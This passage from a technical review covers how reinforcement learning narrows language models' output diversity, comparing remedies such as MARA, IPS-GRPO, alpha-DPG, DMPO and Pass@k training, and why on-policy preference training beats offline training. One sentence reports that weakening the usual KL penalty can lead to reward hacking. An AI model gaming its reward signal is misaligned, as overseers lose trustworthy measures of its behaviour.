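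Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. On GSM8K questions that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 for the original model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and 4 of 6 for the trained one. These samples are small. Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions, but their judge was an 8-billion-parameter language model, which might mark down the untidy writing of a model without fine-tuning. They ran the judge several times on each solution and inspected some difficult cases by hand.

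Code is a cleaner test because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover on code, so lucky guesses can't fully explain it. However, Wen and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues in which the trained model kept its lead over the original on a programming benchmark.

Another reply is that most training runs are too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues trained for much longer in *ProRL*, which reports reasoning strategies that were inaccessible to the original model "even under extensive sampling". According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* also reports a loss of Pass@k. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains shrank after thousands of steps, and that performance then stalled or began to fall. Longer training may extend what a model can do, but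 the evidence doesn't show that it reliably prevents the loss.

### Counting different correct solutions

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark designed to detect when a model repeats one correct solution. Pass@k does not measure this repetition. Each ModeBench problem has many valid solutions, and a program identifies which one an answer uses. The five types of problem include graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles and short Python programs.

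Counting distinct correct answers among k samples seems the obvious measure, but the count can rise simply because the model is right more often. d'Aliberti and colleagues instead use pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), the chance that two correct answers use different solutions:

PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c²,

where q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c. In the four-answer example, A makes up 6/7 of the correct answers and B makes up 1/7, so PCMD is 0.24. Suppose training removes the bad answers and leaves A at 0.88 and B at 0.12. The expected number of distinct correct answers in eight samples rises from 1.57 to 1.64, but PCMD falls to 0.21 because A has gained on B.

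PCMD is also limited because rare solutions barely affect it. A policy that divides its correct answers evenly between two solutions scores 0.50, while a policy that uses one solution 70% of the time and each of thirty others 1% of the time scores 0.51.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning methods on each of the five types of problem. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python problems, the model could initially solve 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, it could do so for as few as 22.

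They also tested seven leading commercial and open models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph problems eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 distinct colourings on average. On Python problems with several hundred known solutions, 512 attempts produced between one and four distinct solutions. The leading models averaged a PCMD of 0.23. The most varied small model had 0.57 but answered only 27% of its problems correctly. Unlike the Qwen experiment, this comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, because the models differ in many other ways.

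How much losing variety matters depends on the problem. If two colourings of a graph differ only in the names of the colours, a user loses nothing by seeing only one. Different algorithms or meal plans could suit different users, so losing some of them could matter more.

### Open-ended answers and contested values

The trade-off is sharper for stories. In Olmo 3, the Think and Instruct models lost about 63% of their variety on creative writing, measured by embedding distance, but a language-model judge preferred their stories to the pre-trained model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time.

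If one model repeats itself, a user can ask another, but this helps only if the two give different answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied similarity within and across models, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* summarises its result as high homogeneity across a wide range of model families and sizes. On ModeBench, by contrast, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that different models settled on different solutions, so combining answers from two models covered more solutions than either did alone. The tasks may account for the difference. Two models are unlikely to choose the same solution to a puzzle with hundreds of equally valid ones, but similar training text and human preferences could lead them to the same joke or piece of advice.

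The Think model lost especially much variety on PRISM, a dataset that includes questions on contested values, where embedding distance fell by 78%. Its answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while the Instruct model's did not. The study couldn't determine whether the Think model was expressing several points of view or was merely inconsistent. Its measures also couldn't identify which views had disappeared. A model might use varied arguments for one side of a dispute and never present the other, or give answers that have similar embeddings but still include both sides.

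## Objectives that keep several good answers

In ordinary training with a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's 6 to 1 ratio of A to B, so a developer who wants B to be as likely as A has to change the objective. The simplest change is to add an entropy bonus. Other methods alter the target distribution, the divergence that training minimises, or the way training scores a group of samples.

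### The entropy bonus

An entropy bonus adds α H(π) to the average reward. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r/α) and does not depend on the reference model, so answers with equal rewards are equally likely. With α = 0.25, the four-answer policy would end at about (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01).

A real language model can produce far more than two bad answers. If wrong texts outnumber right ones by 10¹⁰⁰ to 1, the right texts get most of the probability only when α is below about 0.004. At that α, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer about 10¹⁰ times as likely as another. GX-Chen and colleagues note that entropy bonuses have the same flaw as KL penalties.

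Entropy also doesn't distinguish switching synonyms from switching methods. In the grid experiment described earlier, GRPO stopped reaching one of two equally good goals despite an entropy bonus.

### Raising the reward of rare good answers

Mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), the remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, keeps the KL penalty and adjusts the rewards. Under the optimal policy, A and B are equally likely when

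r(B) − r(A) = β [log π_ref(A) − log π_ref(B)].

A is six times as likely as B under the reference model, so B needs an extra reward of β log 6, or about 1.79β. With a β of 0.02, that is only 0.036. MARA applies the condition to every good answer:

1. Decide which answers count as good.
2. Choose as the anchor a good answer that is likely under the reference model.
3. Give each other good answer y the anchor's reward plus β[log π_ref(anchor) − log π_ref(y)].
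4. Leave the remaining rewards unchanged and train as usual.

With β = 1 and rewards of 1 and 0, this changes the target in the example from (0.74, 0.12, 0.11, 0.02) to (0.46, 0.46, 0.07, 0.01). The bad answers' share also falls, because B's extra weight increases the total by which every weight is divided.

Substituting MARA's reward into the KL-penalised objective cancels the two log π_ref(y) terms for a good answer, leaving a constant minus β log π(y). MARA therefore acts as an entropy bonus among good answers and as an ordinary KL penalty among the rest, which keeps the vast number of bad texts from taking up most of the target distribution's probability.

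The cancellation makes errors in the reward more harmful. If a checker mistakenly accepts a strange answer, MARA raises that answer's reward, by more the less likely the answer was under the reference model. The target also treats each distinct text as a separate answer, so a proof method that a model can write in a hundred ways would get a hundred times the probability of one that it can write in only one way.

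GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models, with and without verifiable rewards, and on a model that generates molecules. They report that it increased diversity without reducing quality, with either a forward or a reverse KL penalty.

Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the current probability of its outcome, treating that probability as a fixed number when they compute the gradient. This inverse probability scaling cancels the factor of π(y) that gives common answers the largest updates. With independent logits, the change in an outcome's logit is proportional to

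r(y) − π(y) R,

where R is the sum of the rewards of all outcomes. The change is zero when each outcome's probability equals its share of R. In the four-answer example, the first step changes the logits by −0.20 for A, +0.80 for B, −0.50 for C and −0.10 for D, giving about (0.54, 0.24, 0.17, 0.05). A becomes less likely even though it is a good answer.

This update is R times the forward KL step, q(y) − π(y), with q proportional to reward. Inverse probability scaling therefore changes both the target and the divergence, although Sinha and colleagues present it as a correction to expected reward. The new target depends on the zero point of the reward scale. If A earned 1.0, B 0.9, and the bad answers C and D 0.5 each, the model would still give C or D about a third of the time at the end of training.

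Their algorithm, IPS-GRPO, estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in the group, with a minimum of ε to prevent extreme weights. It divides each reward by the estimate for that outcome and then runs GRPO. In the earlier group of twelve A, two B, five C and one D, each A would get a reward of 1.67 and each B a reward of 10, provided ε is no higher than 0.1. The group mean would be 2, so the A answers would have a negative advantage.

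Sinha and colleagues compared IPS-GRPO with GRPO and FlowRL on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid answers. FlowRL, which Zhu, Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, targets a distribution based on exponentiated rewards and learns its normalising constant during training. The table shows the percentage of all valid answers that appeared in the trained model's samples.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
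|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

The gains are large but depend on group size and ε. On causal graphs, the best of 15 combinations reached 43.9%. Groups of four reached 17.6%, barely above GRPO, and groups of 32 reached 25.6% to 35.3%.

These percentages measure variety among valid answers, not how often an answer is valid. The molecule experiments are more informative about quality because they count distinct molecules with rewards above a threshold. On one task, with 10,000 reward evaluations, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 molecules above 0.80, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method. It found 1,580 above 0.85, compared with 418 for REINVENT.

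The algorithm needs a way to check whether two samples have the same outcome. This is easy for graphs and molecules, but in mathematics all correct solutions to a problem usually share one final answer. Comparing final answers would therefore count them as a single outcome and do nothing to preserve different methods. Even in the grid experiment, where IPS-GRPO kept both goals, the policy narrowed to a few paths towards each one.

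### From mode-covering to mode-seeking

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy towards the reference model restricted to correct answers, which preserves their relative probabilities. In the example, this target is (0.86, 0.14, 0, 0). The paper varies the divergence used to approach the target. It builds on f-DPG, a method from Go and colleagues (2023) that minimises any f-divergence to such a target using the policy's own samples. An f-divergence averages a convex function of the ratio π/q over the target q, and both directions of KL are special cases. The α-divergences run continuously from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1.

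The method, α-DPG, gives each sampled answer a pseudo-reward of

(q/π)^(1−α) − 1, capped at 10,

and subtracts the average pseudo-reward of the other samples for that prompt. Suppose training has already brought the policy to about (0.88, 0.06, 0.05, 0.02). B is then well below its target of 0.14, and its pseudo-reward is 1.38 at α = 0, 0.54 at α = 0.5 and 0.001 at α = 0.999. The pseudo-reward is close to 0 for A and exactly −1 for C and D at every setting. Near α = 1, the update therefore rewards only correctness, as REINFORCE does.

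α also determines how heavily the divergence penalizes a loss of accuracy relative to a loss of variety. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the divergence splits into a penalty for wrong answers and a term for the mismatch among correct ones. As α approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit while the mismatch term stays finite. The next table applies their formula to the starting policy and to a policy that always gives A.

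| Policy | Divergence at α = 0.25 | Divergence at α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, wrong 30% of the time | 0.45 | 30 |
| Always A | 0.58 | 0.16 |

At α = 0.25, the starting policy is closer to the target despite its errors. At α = 0.99, it is much further away.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek theorem prover on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each proof mechanically. They then sampled 256 proofs for each of 200 held-out problems. The last column below gives the entropy of the premises, which are the earlier theorems and lemmas that the proofs use.

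| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 3.23 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9 | 87.5 | 4.27 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

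Compared with GRPO, the α = 0.25 model solved 15 more problems within 256 attempts but lost 8 points of Pass@1. Intermediate values of α gave a fairly smooth trade-off between the two. Simpler methods came close. GRPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 solved only three fewer problems than the α = 0.25 model, and the bonus for unlikely proofs roughly matched α = 0.9. Yue and colleagues found that a KL penalty failed to preserve Pass@k, but theirs was a hundred times weaker than the one used here.

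Small differences in Pass@256 mean little on 200 problems. Setting α to 0.96 looks like the best compromise, with a Pass@1 of 69.6% and a Pass@256 of 86.0%, but Pass@256 drops to 81.5% at α = 0.97.

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the divergence, not the target, causes diversity loss, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues blame the target. Much of the disagreement is about what should count as diverse. With binary rewards and a small β, both papers describe nearly the same target, in which A is six times as likely as B. GX-Chen and colleagues consider that ratio a defect, while Kruszewski and colleagues consider it part of the original model's diversity, which training should preserve. Consistent with that aim, α-DPG at low α kept premise entropy close to its original level but never raised it.

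The experiment also doesn't show whether α affects the results by changing the path of training or by changing which policy is best among those the network can represent. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising α gradually during training to separate these explanations, but leave the test to future work.

In α-DPG, the samples come from the current policy. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, derive losses from the same family that keep the same minimum when the samples come from elsewhere, as long as those samples can include every answer in the target. Let Δ be log π(y) minus the log of the target probability. Their construction gives

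loss = [exp(−(1−α)Δ) − 1 + (1−α)Δ] / (1−α)²,

which approaches Δ²/2 as α approaches 1. On the policy's own samples, the average gradient equals that of the α-divergence. The squared version was already in use, and Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model with a variant of it.

The squared loss is 2.65 whether an answer is ten times too likely or ten times too unlikely. At α = 0, the loss is 1.40 for the answer that is too likely and 6.70, nearly five times as much, for the one that is too unlikely. Fawkes and Hartford found that policies trained with losses nearer the mode-covering end discovered more modes on a synthetic grid and had higher entropy in the molecule and language-model experiments. Higher entropy alone doesn't show that the additional answers were good.

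### Matching the distribution within a group

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) approximate forward KL using only the answers in a GRPO group. Their method, DMPO, assigns each answer a target share proportional to its exponentiated reward. It computes the policy's share from the average log-probability per token, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. It then adds the squared difference between the two shares to the GRPO loss. They chose squared error because the gradient of forward KL can become very large when an answer is unlikely.

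The averaging also weakens the pressure to keep rare answers. If one of two correct 300-token answers is six times as likely as the other, their shares differ by only about 0.6%.

Li and colleagues tested DMPO on hard optimisation problems presented as images, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. They measured the success rate, which is the percentage of answers that satisfy the rules. They also measured a quality ratio, which compares each valid solution with one from a heuristic solver and gives invalid solutions zero.

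| Method | Success rate | Quality ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.7 | 38.4 |
| FlowRL | 58.6 | 38.9 |
| Pass@k training, Meta version | 56.0 | 33.3 |
| Pass@k training, Seed version | 62.7 | 34.8 |
| DMPO | 61.9 | 43.1 |

DMPO had the best quality ratio but did not have the highest success rate, although the paper claims it did. On six mathematics benchmarks, it averaged 44.5%, compared with 42.5% for GRPO and 40.2% for FlowRL. Researchers promoting competing methods reported FlowRL's weak results on these benchmarks and on HypoSpace. Li and colleagues attribute the results to FlowRL's loss, which is still a reverse KL.

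These scores show that DMPO finds better solutions, but not that it keeps several of them. Its policy had lower entropy than GRPO's, and Li and colleagues interpret this as "structured diversity" rather than random variation. Counting distinct good solutions per problem would test that interpretation. Training with the matching term alone gave a quality ratio of 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO's, so the improvement required both terms.

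Other proposals change only the penalty for drifting from the reference model. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have overlooked alternative f-divergences as a remedy for diversity collapse. *SAGE* (2026) cautions that weakening or replacing the usual penalty can raise Pass@k but often destabilises training, which leads to reward hacking or lower Pass@1.

### Training for Pass@k

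Pass@k training rewards a group of samples if at least one is correct. For a prompt with success rate p, the objective is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its gradient is

k (1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p.

This is the ordinary gradient of the success rate multiplied by a weight that depends on the prompt's difficulty. With k = 4, the weight is 2.9 for a prompt the model solves 10% of the time and 0.11 for one it solves 70% of the time.

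The weight is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the exact gradient doesn't favour B over A. For a single prompt, Pass@k training follows the same path as ordinary training at a different speed, so both have the same ratio of A to B at any given success rate. Pass@k training preserves variety by almost stopping once the prompt is easy. With k = 4, the weight is 0.0014 at a success rate of 93%, and most of the narrowing in the four-answer example happens after that point.

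The extra weight on hard prompts can reduce accuracy elsewhere. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that because all prompts share the same network, one parameter update can raise the success rate on some prompts and lower it on others. Suppose an update raises a hard prompt from 0.10 to 0.11 and lowers an easy one from 0.70 to 0.67. Average Pass@1 falls from 0.40 to 0.39, but average Pass@4 rises from 0.668 to 0.680, so the update improves the Pass@k objective while worsening the ordinary one. The paper constructs a similar toy problem in which optimising Pass@k lowers Pass@1.

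In the Lean experiment, Pass@k training barely raised Pass@1, from 55.3% to 55.9%, while GRPO reached 70.0%. The Pass@k run used half of GRPO's learning rate and trained on 16 problems per step instead of 128, so the objective may not explain the whole gap. On the optimisation problems, both versions of Pass@k training found valid solutions slightly more often than GRPO, but their quality ratio was 4 to 5 points lower, which fits an objective that needs only one success per group.

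Song, Kempe and Munos proposed outcome-based exploration, which gives a bonus to final answers that have been rare during training, or penalises repeated answers within a batch. Unlike Pass@k training, it distinguishes between individual answers. It encourages a model to try new final answers to unsolved problems but, like inverse probability scaling, it does not distinguish between different methods that lead to the same answer.

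### Beyond checkable answers

Most of these results come from tasks where a program can check the answer. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from one base model and one Lean dataset. Li and colleagues trained DMPO on the optimisation problems and then tested it on other kinds of visual reasoning, but its average score was only slightly higher than GRPO's (37.1% compared with 36.8%), and those tasks also had definite answers.

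MARA has been tried on tasks without verifiable rewards, but applying any of these methods to stories, advice or contested questions requires judging which answers are good enough to keep. A reward model can do this, but MARA would amplify its errors. Inverse probability scaling also needs a rule for when two stories or opinions count as the same outcome.

In safety training, keeping more of the original distribution may be a mistake. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that preserving diversity with their method weakens adherence to the verifier, which matters little for theorem proving but could be more serious when developers want a model to follow a policy. If C and D were dangerous answers, the starting model, which gives bad answers 30% of the time, would still be closer to the target, measured with α = 0.25, than a model that always gave A.

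## What answers from the current model add

In preference training, a reward model fitted to stored comparisons usually scores new answers from the policy. Those answers add no new human judgement, yet training on them often works better than training directly on the stored comparisons. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers need to know when and why it helps.

### Varying fresh samples and negative gradients separately

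PPO trains on fresh samples and makes bad answers less likely. Supervised fine-tuning on stored answers does neither, so comparing the two methods can't show which difference matters. Tajwar and colleagues varied the two choices separately, starting with an artificial problem where they knew the exact reward.

In that problem, an answer is a sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and its reward is the average of its tokens' rewards. The reference model gives higher probability to low-numbered tokens. There are two reward functions, R1, which peaks at token 70, and R2, which peaks at token 20. Token 70 is about one-eighth as likely as token 20 under the reference model, so an answer made entirely of token 70 is about a billion times less likely than one made entirely of token 20.

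They then trained language models on three tasks that reward only the length of the answer.

| Task | Rewarded length | How likely the best answers are under the reference model | Stored comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | as short as possible | unlikely | similar to the reference model's answers |
| Mode Length | close to the average of 203 tokens | likely | similar to the reference model's answers |
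| Skew Length | as short as possible | unlikely | 95% cut to much shorter lengths |

Finally, they used two ordinary preference datasets, AlpacaFarm with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and UltraFeedback with Mistral 7B. They used a separate "gold" reward model instead of human judges.

### Stale batches and repeated passes

Sampled answers can become stale in two ways, both of which Tajwar and colleagues tested. A developer can draw a large batch and train on it in small portions, so the policy has changed before training reaches the last portion. The developer can also make several passes over the same batch.

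Large batches slowed learning when good answers were rare. In the ten-token problem, best-of-N learned faster and reached a higher reward when it drew small batches often, for the same total number of samples. Stale answers hurt much less under R2, whose best answers were already common. On Min Length, PPO improved faster with batches of 64 or 128 answers than with 192 or 256, although every gradient step used 64 answers in all four runs. The gap was larger on Skew Length. On Mode Length, batch size made almost no difference, and the runs with the freshest data were sometimes unstable. REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression (RWR) showed similar patterns, and on AlpacaFarm both reached a higher gold reward with fresher answers.

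The length tasks suggest a reason. Suppose the shortest answers in the first batch have about 100 tokens. Once the policy has learned from them, a new batch may include answers of 60 tokens, while training on the old batch would keep pulling the policy towards 100 tokens. On Mode Length, the first batch already contains nearly ideal answers, so a new batch adds little.

Repeated passes over the same batch did less harm. PPO performed about as well with eight passes as with one. Best-of-N did better with two passes than with one, but many passes made it worse. RWR showed no steady trend in the ten-token problem, where it learned faster with five passes than with two, and faster with ten than with seven. Tajwar and colleagues credit PPO's robustness to clipping, which removes the gradient from answers whose probability has changed too much. Best-of-N has no such mechanism and keeps pulling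 the policy back towards the older one. But clipping can't be the whole explanation, because PPO also used it in the large-batch runs, and staleness still slowed those.

### Negative gradients on stored and fresh answers

To isolate the negative gradient, Tajwar and colleagues compared methods that all trained on stored answers. In the ten-token problem, IPO found better policies than best-of-N or RWR. Adding a penalty on the answers that best-of-N rejects closed much of the gap, but training stayed stable only if the penalty stopped below a certain probability. IPO's advantage again depended on the reward. Under R2, RWR came closer to IPO, and in a simpler version with one-token answers, best-of-N beat IPO.

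On Min Length and Skew Length, DPO shortened answers far more than supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers did, but the two were about equal on Mode Length. DPO also improved the gold reward much more on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. On AlpacaFarm, it made both the preferred and rejected answers less likely, whereas on UltraFeedback it made the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's pairs were easier to separate because their answers came from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

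The last experiments combined the two tools. On-policy DPO samples several answers from the current policy, ranks them with a reward model and trains on pairs drawn from the ranking. The table shows each method's final results and time to converge. Shorter answers are better on both length tasks.

| Method | Reward under R1 | Min Length, tokens | Min Length, hours | Skew Length, tokens | Skew Length, hours |
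|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 11.8 | 0.12 |
| On-policy RWR | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| PPO | 0.92 | 20.5 | 4.8 | 15.8 | 7.3 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

On-policy DPO or IPO had the best or joint-best result on every task. On Min Length, offline DPO also reached one token, so using answers from the current model saved time but did not change the outcome. The rankings of the other methods are less certain. On Skew Length, the other three differ by less than the reported uncertainty, which is 14 tokens for offline DPO alone. Tajwar and colleagues caution that on-policy DPO will not always beat PPO.

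The evidence is strongest on when fresh samples and negative gradients help. Min Length and Mode Length differ mainly in which answers earn a reward, and the advantage of both techniques largely disappears when the model already gives those answers often. A developer who only wants a model to do what it already does slightly more consistently may therefore need neither. The study left the effect of poor reward models for later work, so the experiments do not show how far the result extends to them.

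### Better results without new information

A reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons used to train it, and sampling from the policy can't add any. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argued from this that the success of on-policy training needs an explanation. They proved that, under ideal conditions, training on-policy should make no difference.

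A policy π can act as its own reward model if the reward of an answer y is log π(y). If the policies and the reward models can express exactly the same set of reward functions, fitting either one to the comparisons by maximum likelihood selects the same function r. The second stage of RLHF, here with an entropy bonus, optimizes toward the policy proportional to exp(r). Since r is log π, that policy is π itself, so RLHF produces the same policy as direct training. A similar proof covers DPO with a reference model, provided the policy can represent the optimum.

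They also analyze SPIN, which treats a person's answer as preferred and the model's own fresh answer as rejected, without anyone judging the model's answer. With a linear loss, SPIN's average update is identical to that of supervised fine-tuning, because the gradient of log π averages to zero over the policy's own answers. Pushing down fresh answers indiscriminately therefore only adds noise to the update.

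Experiments contradicted the first prediction. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO for both offline and online runs, with the same starting model, settings and number of gradient steps. In the online runs, they sampled 25 answers per prompt, scored them with a reward model trained on the same comparisons as offline DPO, and paired the best with the worst. GPT-4o preferred the online models' summaries. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without additional human data.

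Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, had found the same advantage on four datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They trained policies online and offline with the IPO loss and compared them at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Online training gave better results at most KL values and higher peak performance on every dataset, even though they tuned the offline runs more extensively.

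Both groups then tried to rule out possible causes of the gap. Tang and colleagues concluded that neither low variety nor low quality in the stored answers convincingly explained it. The gap also persisted with larger policies and with a loss that doesn't contrast pairs of answers. The change that reliably helped offline training was using stored answers close to what the starting policy would write, which imitates the first stage of online training.

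Swamy and colleagues tested whether extra samples make the optimisation easier, even if they contain no new information. They nearly tripled the number of training examples by sampling answers to additional prompts, but the results barely changed. To test whether reward models benefit more than policies from broad training data, they trained everything on answers from a single model. Online DPO still improved on the offline policy. These results make it less likely that either cause is the full explanation, but they acknowledge that each might contribute.

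### Answers missing from the comparisons

Stored comparisons give no direct evidence about answers they don't include. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) uses this fact to explain the online advantage. Let C be the largest possible value of π(y)/π_ref(y) for any policy and answer. In the four-answer example, C is 20, because a policy that always gave D would give it 20 times as often as the reference model. C is vastly larger for a language model, because a 100-token answer with an average token probability of 0.01 under the reference model contributes a ratio of 10²⁰⁰.

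Their guarantee for DPO says that the policy falls short of the best KL-penalised objective by at most a constant times C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of DPO's implied reward on the reference model's answers. With C so large, the guarantee is of little use. They also prove that the difficulty is real when the reference model never gives some answer. Consider a policy whose implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), is too low by √ε on every answer in the data. The comparisons can't reveal this error, because it cancels when the loss subtracts one reward from the other. But the error multiplies the probability of each of those answers by exp(−√ε/β), and the lost probability must go to other answers. If √ε is 0.01 and β is 0.1, about 9.5% of the policy's probability could go to an answer that the reference model never gives, which would make the reverse KL infinite.

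Online RLHF is less exposed. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R. The trained policy must score at least as well as the reference model on the KL-penalised objective, since staying put is an option. Its average reward can exceed the reference model's by at most 2R, so the penalty β KL(π || π_ref) can't exceed 2R either. This gives

KL(π || π_ref) ≤ 2R/β.

Only policies within that distance now matter, and the largest ratio among them replaces C in the guarantee. The argument requires bounded scores. Developers often clip or normalise scores to bound them, but DPO's implied reward is unbounded.

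The theoretical separation is narrower than it looks. With R = 1 and β = 0.02, the bound on the KL is 100, which still permits a policy that always gives one answer with a reference probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. A 100-token answer with an average token probability of 0.37 is about that unlikely. The negative result for DPO shows that some bad policy fits the comparisons, but it doesn't show that training would lead to it. With independent logits, DPO steps on pairs drawn from A, B and C never change D's logit, so only shared parameters could cause a large unexpected change in D's probability.

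Such surprises can even be useful. Song and colleagues describe three equally likely answers by the feature vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose the second answer is preferred to the third in the stored pair. One step with a weight of 1 raises the first answer's probability from 0.33 to 0.51, although that answer isn't in the data, and lowers the second's to 0.31. This likelihood displacement is benign if the first answer is the best of the three.

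HyPO was designed to test the coverage explanation in practice. It runs DPO on stored pairs and adds a reverse KL penalty estimated from the current policy's answers, which don't need to be scored. On Reddit summaries with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, HyPO's win rate was 46.4%, against 42.2% for DPO, and the KL fell from 45 to 27. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 50.5% against 44.4%, and the KL fell from 69 to 49. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO had achieved in comparable experiments, so drift towards unseen answers seems to explain only part of the online advantage. Swamy and colleagues also point out that their online and offline runs used the same form of regularisation and still differed.

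This explanation is consistent with the finding of Tang and colleagues that coverage does not explain the gap, because they used "coverage" in a different sense. They asked whether online training benefits from a more varied set of answers, whereas the theory concerns answers that a policy starts to give during training, which even a varied stored dataset may not contain.

### Judging an answer and writing one

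A policy can rank stored answers well and still write poor ones. Suppose all the comparisons in the example prefer A or B to C. A policy with probabilities of (0.06, 0.03, 0.01, 0.90) ranks every compared pair correctly but gives the bad answer D 90% of the time. Tang and colleagues saw a milder version in trained models. Offline policies were better than online ones at classifying which of two answers was preferred, but their own answers were worse, and classification accuracy correlated little with the quality of the answers a policy wrote.

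Separate reward models are also better at evaluating answers. Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model, which scores a complete answer, with one that adds up a policy's token log-probabilities. They trained both from the same starting model on the same comparisons. The ordinary model predicted held-out preferences more accurately. Including the reference model in the log-probability score, as DPO does, lowered accuracy further. The ranking was the same when they used each model to select the best of many sampled summaries.

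They suggest that judging an answer is simpler than writing one. They give the example of a maze, where checking a path only requires confirming that it reaches the goal without passing through a wall, while walking the maze requires knowing the right direction at every position. Neural networks often learn simpler functions from fewer examples, so a limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn a good judge but not a good writer. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some fairly simple judge, whereas DPO searches among all policies. This would resolve the conflict with their theorem, which assumed that neither stage favours simple functions.

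A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as one of the same size, while a much larger one did no better. This supports the hypothesis because we would expect it if judging summaries is easy. However, noisy human comparisons could also limit reward models of all sizes to the same accuracy. Swamy and colleagues claim only to have found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others.

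If this is right, fresh answers are useful because scoring them lets the policy learn from what the reward model has learned. A reward model may generalise correctly to an answer that was not in the comparisons, but the policy benefits only if the reward model scores that answer during training.

### Borrowed answers and forgetting

If fresh answers help because they are close to what the model would say, answers from another model should help less. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested this in seven European languages. They sampled 64 answers per prompt and scored them with a reward model. They used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the answer closest to two standard deviations below the average score as the rejected one. They ran DPO on EuroLLM-9B and the smaller aya-3B, each with its own answers, then trained EuroLLM-9B again with aya-3B's answers.

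They also measured forgetting, the loss of abilities a model had before fine-tuning. Their benchmark suite, EuroEval, covers skills the models already had to some degree, such as reading comprehension and general knowledge. The table shows the change in score after training on all seven languages together, averaged over those languages.

| Training method | Source of the answers | EuroLLM-9B | aya-3B |
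|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | existing dataset, mostly translated | −6.3 | −7.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the best answers | the model itself | 0.0 | −7.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the best answers | aya-3B | −6.8 | – |
| DPO | the model itself | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| DPO | aya-3B | +0.2 | – |

For DPO, the borrowed answers did slightly worse on average, but they did better than EuroLLM-9B's own answers in Danish and Italian. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the answers matters and their quality does not. The experiment can't separate source from quality, because the borrowed answers came from a smaller model. Zhang and colleagues also sampled aya-3B at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM-9B at 0.7, so if they reused those samples, the borrowed pairs were probably less varied. The result agrees with Tajwar and colleagues but supports them only weakly.

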